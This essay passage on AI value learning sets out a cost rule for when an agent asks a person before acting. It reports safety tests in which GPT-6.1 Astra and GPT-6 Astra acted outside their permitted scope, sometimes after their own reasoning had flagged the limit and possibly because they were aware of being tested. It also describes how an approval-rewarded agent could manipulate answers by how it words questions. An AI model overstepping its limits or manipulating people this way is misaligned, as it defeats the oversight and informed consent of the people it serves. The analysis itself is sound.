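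Even if these optimists are right about understanding, a system can predict what someone would want and still do something else, as a swindler might. De Font-Reaulx sets this problem aside by assuming that the AI's goal is to maximise *V′*, its model of the person's values. Armstrong considers the problem a reason to build value generalisation into a system's goals from the start, because a system that only learned to predict people's values might never act on them.

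According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. These failures do not show whether the model misjudged what users wanted or judged it correctly and went ahead anyway. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise red flags* reports that OpenAI still had to investigate the cause.

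More direct evidence comes from an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute tested in simulated cyberattacks without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes took an action after its written reasoning had identified it as outside the permitted scope. The institute noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced this behaviour. But predicting the testers' wishes better would not have helped in those cases, because the model had already identified the limit.

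### When to ask

An agent that does act on a person's wishes can often ask about them. Suppose *p* is the chance that its prediction is wrong, *L* is the loss if it acts on a wrong prediction, and *c* is the cost of asking, including delay and annoyance. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when:

*p* × *L* > *c*

With invented figures and a cost of $2 per question:

| Decision | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Ask? |
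|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which batteries to buy | 10% | $6 | $0.60 | No |
| Which evening to book a restaurant | 20% | $50 | $10 | Yes |
| Whether to sell a family piano | 2% | $5,000 | $100 | Yes |

The agent is surest about the piano but should still ask, because a mistake would be so serious. It shouldn't ask about everything, though. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. People also stop answering, as they did with nearly all the prompts on MovieLens.

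Asking a person one good question can improve many decisions. In the CoinRun experiment, the agent that had a person's answer got the coin 6.28 percentage points more often than the one that pursued both goals, or about 3,140 extra coins over 50,000 levels. To find such questions, the commenter on Armstrong's earlier plan suggests listing every reasonable reading of what the person wants and asking about cases where the readings disagree. For Carla and Dev, a question about the free shuttle would distinguish between the readings.

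The rule's weak point is that the agent has to estimate *p* itself. A model with no data about driverless trains may assign its forecast as much confidence as it would for any other train. If it puts the chance of error at one in a million when the true figure is one in three, it will act when it should ask first. The first stage of Armstrong's programme, recognising a new situation, would therefore be useful even without the other two.

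The rule also doesn't help when the agent can't reach the person because she is unconscious or the decision has to be made in seconds. The agent could choose something she can reverse later, or something that does fairly well under every plausible reading of her wishes. The second approach worked in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin and still reach the end of the level. That approach may be impossible when the readings conflict, such as when one means selling a piano and another means keeping it.

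Sometimes the person is available but can't grasp the outcome well enough to judge it. If her answer would be wrong with probability *q*, asking reduces the chance of error only from *p* to *q*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*. When she is as likely to be wrong as the agent, asking doesn't improve accuracy. A better explanation can reduce *q*, but to explain something unprecedented the agent has to decide which details matter to her, which is part of what it was trying to find out. She may still want a say for its own sake, as the sister probably would about the piano, but the rule doesn't count that unless *L* includes her resentment at not being asked.

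The wording of a question can also affect the answer. The sister would say yes if asked about swapping an unused piano for a dry roof, but no if asked about selling her mother's piano, even though both describe the same sale. If developers rewarded an agent for getting approval, it could learn to ask about the roof, and the rule would count her "yes" as correct.
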